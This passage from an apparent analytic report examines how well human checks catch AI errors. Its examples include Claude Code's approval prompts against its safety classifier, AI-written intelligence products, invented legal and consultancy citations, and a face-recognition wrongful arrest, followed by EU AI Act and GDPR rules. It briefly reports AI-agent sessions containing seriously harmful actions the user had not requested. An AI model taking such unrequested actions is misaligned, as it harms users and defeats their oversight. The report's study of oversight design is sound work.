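Catch rates also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so the testers who saw it late may have been clicking through requests faster from the start. Still, the fall is consistent with frequent stops tiring reviewers, and it is a reason not to add a checkpoint for every small step.

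Programmers guarding their own projects might do better than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment where nothing dangerous could happen. The study also came from Anthropic, which was using the results to promote its classifier. Reviewers have to let safe commands through as well as stop dangerous ones. The comparison covers only the dangerous ones, because Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test.

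Its data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

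In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. The agent now carries on unless the classifier blocks an action. When that happens, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions manually again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some probably do so because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong, but people clearly engage with plans more than with single commands. The safety-training team might therefore benefit more from carefully checking how the AI interprets the rule before it starts than from having 200 separate "accept" buttons. If the team keeps the buttons, it should plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

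### Practice in intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysis resembles the safety-training assessment more closely than code review does, because analysts weigh sources of uneven quality and write a judgment for someone else to act on. Intelligence agencies have published their plans and rules for AI but have released very little evidence of how well these work.

#### Labels and review

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and produces maps, distributes some products that no person has touched. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that these are labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also shows whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product, and software fills in those details.

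In this report's terms, this is a clean handoff with a very short handoff record. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said readers such as military commanders need the label so they can assess the product and ask questions. That leaves the reader to decide whether to check the product, though the reader may not have the original image or the time. Whitworth said a person may need to double-check results used for targeting, warning and safe navigation, but he described no procedure for doing so.

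Deputy Director Michael Ellis of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) announced in April 2026 that AI had also produced an intelligence report there for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement. It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out.

Under Ellis's plans for ordinary analysis, AI "coworkers" will help draft key judgments, edit text, flag trends for analysts to review, and compare drafts with the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports his assurance that people will continue to make the important decisions.

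In one of those tasks, the AI checks a person's draft, which reverses the usual checkpoint. But if the same system helped write the key judgments, it may overlook its own mistakes. A separate model would be a somewhat better checker, but the correlation between models' errors suggests that a human reviewer would still add more.

#### What the analytic standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for every analytic product of the American intelligence agencies in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. Belfer Center (2024) traces the standards to a law that drew on the inquiries into the 11 September attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The directive doesn't mention AI, so the points about AI below are interpretations of its general rules.

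Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality, such as age, access and possible bias. An AI summary can't replace the documents it summarises, because the analyst has to know how good they are. After a clean handoff, she could meet this duty only if the handoff record contained that information or she opened the documents herself.

The directive also requires products to separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments. They should state any assumption the argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. A good handoff record would already contain most of this.

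The directive's rule on alternatives is the most relevant to parallel independent analysis. It requires analysts to identify and assess plausible competing hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large. An AI working separately could supply some of these, provided it doesn't see the analyst's conclusion first. But a tiebreaker who picks one answer and discards the other would hide a disagreement that readers may need to know about. The directive calls for telling readers about significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies. A team that applied this principle to a serious dispute between an analyst and an AI would report the losing view and why it was rejected.

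Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed a newer standard in December 2024 that explicitly covers AI. It sets out how to cite public and commercial data, including AI-generated reporting and the output of generative AI, and how to describe a source's credibility. A citation lets a reader trace a claim to an AI system, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the claim.

#### Reported results

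In a May 2025 speech, Whitworth said that automation had allowed NGA to make 7,500 maps of Latin America in about seven and a half weeks, when the previous process would have taken seven and a half years (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). Another system cut the time needed to prepare port data by 90 per cent.

He gave no error rate for the maps and did not say how long people spent checking them. If one careful check took an hour, checking every map would occupy 25 people for the full seven and a half weeks.

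The speech's only accuracy figure is for a system that sorts 1,100 maritime safety messages a day, which reportedly led to 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors. This is hard to use without the original error rate. If 10 per cent of messages had errors before, about 72 a day would still have them, compared with about seven if 1 per cent did. Whitworth also didn't explain how the agency counted errors.

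Better measurements should be possible, because Directive 203 requires every agency to run a programme that evaluates its products against the standards. If evaluators rated AI-assisted and other reports without knowing which were which, an agency could find out whether AI affected sourcing or the treatment of alternatives. The reports would still need to be of similar difficulty, since managers may give the AI the easier ones.

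### Skill loss after AI becomes routine

Any pattern that relies on people to catch the AI's errors needs them to keep the skill to do so. The best-known warning that they may lose it comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before it came into routine use and in 22.4 per cent of unaided examinations afterwards.

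That is a relative fall of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI. The rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, so it depends on the patients as well as the doctor. Without AI, it was 40.4 per cent in one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews and 20.3 per cent in another. The rate could fall with no loss of skill if the patients examined without AI in the later period had fewer adenomas, or if doctors were busier.

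Doctors who are used to prompts might also look less carefully without them. This would harm patients just as much as a loss of skill, but it might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while lost skill could need retraining. Researchers can't distinguish the two by comparing detection rates.

Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are, which seems fair. There is stronger evidence that the software helps while it is running. It raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one trial and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in the other. A hospital that always has the software available may therefore still gain overall, even if its doctors become somewhat worse at working without it.

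A team that needs independent human judgments has more to lose. Suppose months of working from AI answers lowered both safety-training analysts' unaided accuracy from 80 to 74 per cent. This drop is hypothetical, since a detection rate isn't the same as accuracy. If errors are independent and the AI is still right 85 per cent of the time, parallel work would leave about 25 errors in 200 reports instead of 17.6. The AI alone would leave 30, so parallel work would lose more than half its benefit.

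To watch for this, the team should start testing its analysts' unaided work before it introduces the AI, and keep the tests equally difficult over time. If it has enough analysts, it could also introduce the AI to randomly chosen groups at different times. The analysts still waiting for the AI would provide the comparison that the colonoscopy study lacked.

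## What failures show, and the rules on human checks

When a serious error becomes public, courts, clients and journalists try to establish how it happened. Their accounts cover consultancy reports with invented references, court filings that cite non-existent cases, and arrests after a face-recognition match. The invented references and cases got through mostly because checkpoints had become clean handoffs, but the best-documented recent arrest went wrong even though a detective checked the match.

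### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist emailed the department about errors that a welfare academic had noticed, according to correspondence DEWR released under freedom of information. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, but Crawford had confirmed that neither existed.

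The department had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, which it described as publishing tasks. Deloitte told Australia's finance department that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Tadros and Karp (2025) also report, in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, that the first version contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

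Deloitte should have checked all this before delivery. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It didn't say which steps people skipped, so someone may have reviewed the argument and ignored the footnotes. The references, at least, went through two clean handoffs in a row, from the AI to Deloitte's team and from Deloitte to the department.

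The errors came from using AI to complete citations, which sounds like a clerical task. Formatting a citation only rearranges facts, but completing one means supplying missing facts, which a language model may invent. The department had assessed a business case for using AI on the code, but it didn't know AI was also used on the citations. The handoff record left out this use, even though Deloitte's own policy required staff to tell the client about it.

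Whoever added the footnotes could have caught the invented works most easily, by comparing the list with what they had read. Anyone else could have searched for the titles. One error was harder to find because the article was real and the citation got only its title wrong. The journalist also questioned whether that article supported Deloitte's point, and someone has to read it to settle that.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review, and the firm sent a corrected version on 26 September. Tadros and Karp count more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes that had cited nonexistent sources. Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings. That is plausible for findings based on the code, but a legal argument whose source was deleted needs a new source.

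The department demanded the final instalment back, A$97,587 or about 22 per cent of the A$440,000 contract. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that officials confirmed Deloitte had refunded it. The page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists a further corrected version, dated 3 February 2026, so the earlier review apparently left something to correct even though the reviewers knew what kind of error to look for.

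### Court filings that cite invented cases

In the United States, the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whatever tool found the cases, so the signature is meant to be a checkpoint. The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline that a federal court in New York dealt with in 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They submitted at least six decisions, with quotations, that did not exist.

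After the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers could still have looked for the decisions in a legal database or a library. Instead, they stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. This is an extreme case of correlated errors, because the "check" came from the source of the mistake. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, largely for what they did after the challenge.

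In a court case, the other side gains by finding a mistake, a safeguard that most analytic work lacks. But this safeguard works only after delivery, and it takes up the opponent's and the judge's time. Deloitte's report had no opponent, but an academic who happened to know the literature found its errors.

Checking only that the cases existed would not have been enough in *Mata* either. Charlotin's entry lists seven misrepresentations of case law alongside ten fabrications and a false quotation. Some courts now explicitly require checks for both existence and accuracy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

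#### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He counts a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that a party had used AI, which he calls a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

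Most entries involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers who failed to check. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally lists 64 of 100 entries as involving self-represented people and 18 as involving lawyers, though the list includes suspected and disputed cases. Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a judgment, so a clean handoff may be the only pattern they can manage.

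The numbers seem to be falling, with Robert reporting 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI. But the counts for recent quarters may still rise. Charlotin's total grew by 879 between mid-May and late November, while the quarterly figures account for only about 700 new cases in that time, if those in the second quarter were evenly spread. The rest were probably older decisions that he found late. By Vaquill AI's count, American entries involving lawyers had reached 361 by mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025.

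A fall in invented cases also wouldn't mean that lawyers were checking more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly harm the client. A harmful argument built on real judgments is much less likely to end up in a database of this sort.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Lee expected better technology to have solved the problem by now, but still considers it significant. The counts don't show who is right, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

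### A face-recognition lead that became an arrest

In spring 2025, a woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that face-recognition software used by police in neighbouring West Fargo identified a "potential suspect with similar features" to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee. West Fargo police passed this to the Fargo police as intelligence. A Fargo detective compared the bank's video with Lipps's social media photographs and driving licence, and she became a suspect.

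US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. CrimeOnline's *Grandmom Jailed for 5 Months* (2026) reports that she spent about four months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota in late October. According to *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, detectives first interviewed her properly on 19 December. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the offences. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest.

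The software presented the match as a lead, so the police should have gathered other evidence before treating it as an identification. The detective's comparison was a real check, and in that sense this was not a clean handoff. But he checked only for a resemblance, and face-recognition software already picks people who look like the person in the picture, so even a wrong match will usually look right to a human.

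Suppose half of the software's suggestions are correct. A detective who compares photographs confirms 95 per cent of the correct ones but also 70 per cent of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones are lookalikes. A suggestion that he confirms is then correct only 58 per cent of the time:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

Suppose the checker instead asks where the suspect was on the day of the crime. If this check confirms 95 per cent of the correct suggestions and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, a confirmed suggestion is correct 95 per cent of the time. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters so much what a checker looks at. Obtaining Lipps's bank records in June could have prevented her arrest.

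MPR News (2026) reports that Fargo's police chief learned only in March 2026 that the match came from the neighbouring department's software and not from a state database. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* cites charging documents that mention face-recognition software, but the information hadn't reached the chief, who was responsible for the department's safeguards. He admitted mistakes and announced new limits on using the technology to identify unknown people.

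The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* includes Lipps in its list. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued the Detroit police in 2021 over another arrest on the list. The list shows that wrongful arrests have happened in several cities, but it can't be used to calculate what share of matches lead to one.

### What case reports leave open

People hear about these failures because somebody could prove them. Confirming that a book doesn't exist takes minutes, and Lipps had bank records to disprove the match. A weak argument from real sources is much harder to expose, and so is a false match when the suspect was at home alone. Public cases therefore probably over-represent the errors that are easiest to prove, and a modest check would often have caught those.

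Known failures also can't show how often the same arrangement worked. The 587 known failures would be about one in 17,000 if American lawyers had made ten million filings with AI, but about one in 17 if they had made only 10,000. A police force could measure its own rate by recording every match its officers receive, what they did to test it and whether it proved right.

The cases also offer no comparison, because no one did the same job a different way. A second researcher working separately from the AI might have exposed Deloitte's invented references, because the two lists would not have matched. But this would mean compiling the references twice, while looking up each title takes a few minutes and gives a definite answer. A properly done checkpoint therefore seems better for citations, although the cases don't test this. In the Lipps case, a second detective with the same photographs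 might well have agreed with the first.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law nevertheless relies on a second person in cases like hers. Under the current text of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

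Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so the exemption could remove the second check in settings where a false match can put someone in jail.

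The rule has not taken effect yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, amendments postponed it, along with the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. So there is no record yet of whether the second check prevents mistakes.

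If a European police force searched for a bank robber as the North Dakota police did, the rule would probably cover it, unless national law made an exception. The European Commission's examples include software that compares a security camera picture with an indexed collection of pictures from the internet.

A separate provision, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, forbids police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a search when it is run after the event. This rule might not have helped Lipps, because the police could have argued that they also relied on the detective's own comparison.

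#### Are two people who see the match independent?

Article 14(5) requires separate verification, but it doesn't require either person to work without seeing the machine's answer or the other's verdict. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows one of the two to be the person who operates the system, and both to work for the same organisation. It also allows that it may be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a result, but not whether they had seen the machine's answer or each other's verdict first.

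This is checkpoint validation with two reviewers, not parallel independent analysis. Both reviewers start from the same suggested face and will probably compare the same photographs, so a strong resemblance that misleads one is likely to mislead the other, even if they never speak.

The table continues the invented example, in which one photo comparison confirms 70 per cent of wrong matches. The correlation of 0.6 in the third row is also invented.

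| Who checks, and how | Wrong matches confirmed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One person compares photographs | 70 |
| Two people compare photographs, independent errors | 49 |
| Two people compare photographs, error correlation 0.6 | about 62 |
| One person compares photographs, another checks where the suspect was | about 4 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the two kinds of evidence fail independently, which is more plausible than it would be for two checks of the same face. Every row except the first would meet the two-person requirement. An organisation can get more from the rule than a second signature by giving the two checkers different evidence.

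If it has only photographs, it could show the second person the suggested face among several similar ones without saying which one the software chose, as in a police line-up. That person might still pick the wrong face, but the software's answer wouldn't have influenced the choice. In the experiments with doctors, seeing an AI's verdict first didn't always lower accuracy, but the doctors had information about the patient that could contradict the AI. A second photo checker may have only the resemblance to go on.

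An inspector will find it easier to count the human checkers than to judge their work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that checkers must catch. A police force could still measure the share its checkers catch by planting false matches, provided it makes sure that nobody acts on them.

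### When following a score counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their own view and contest the decision.

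A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. If SCHUFA only prepared the decision and the lender made it, Article 22 might apply to neither of them.

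The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection, partly because the lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

The judgment is therefore about how much the human decision depends on the score, whereas Article 14(5) specifies how many people must check. In a case like Fargo, two detectives who glanced at the same photographs could satisfy a rule about the number of checkers, but a court that asked what the arrest was really based on might conclude that it was the software's match. It isn't settled whether European courts will read "solely" in the AI Act's rule for police in the same way.

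The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Counting how often staff agree with the score would be a poor guide, as counting approvals was in Claude Code. A lender could learn more by having staff judge a random sample of applications before they see the score.
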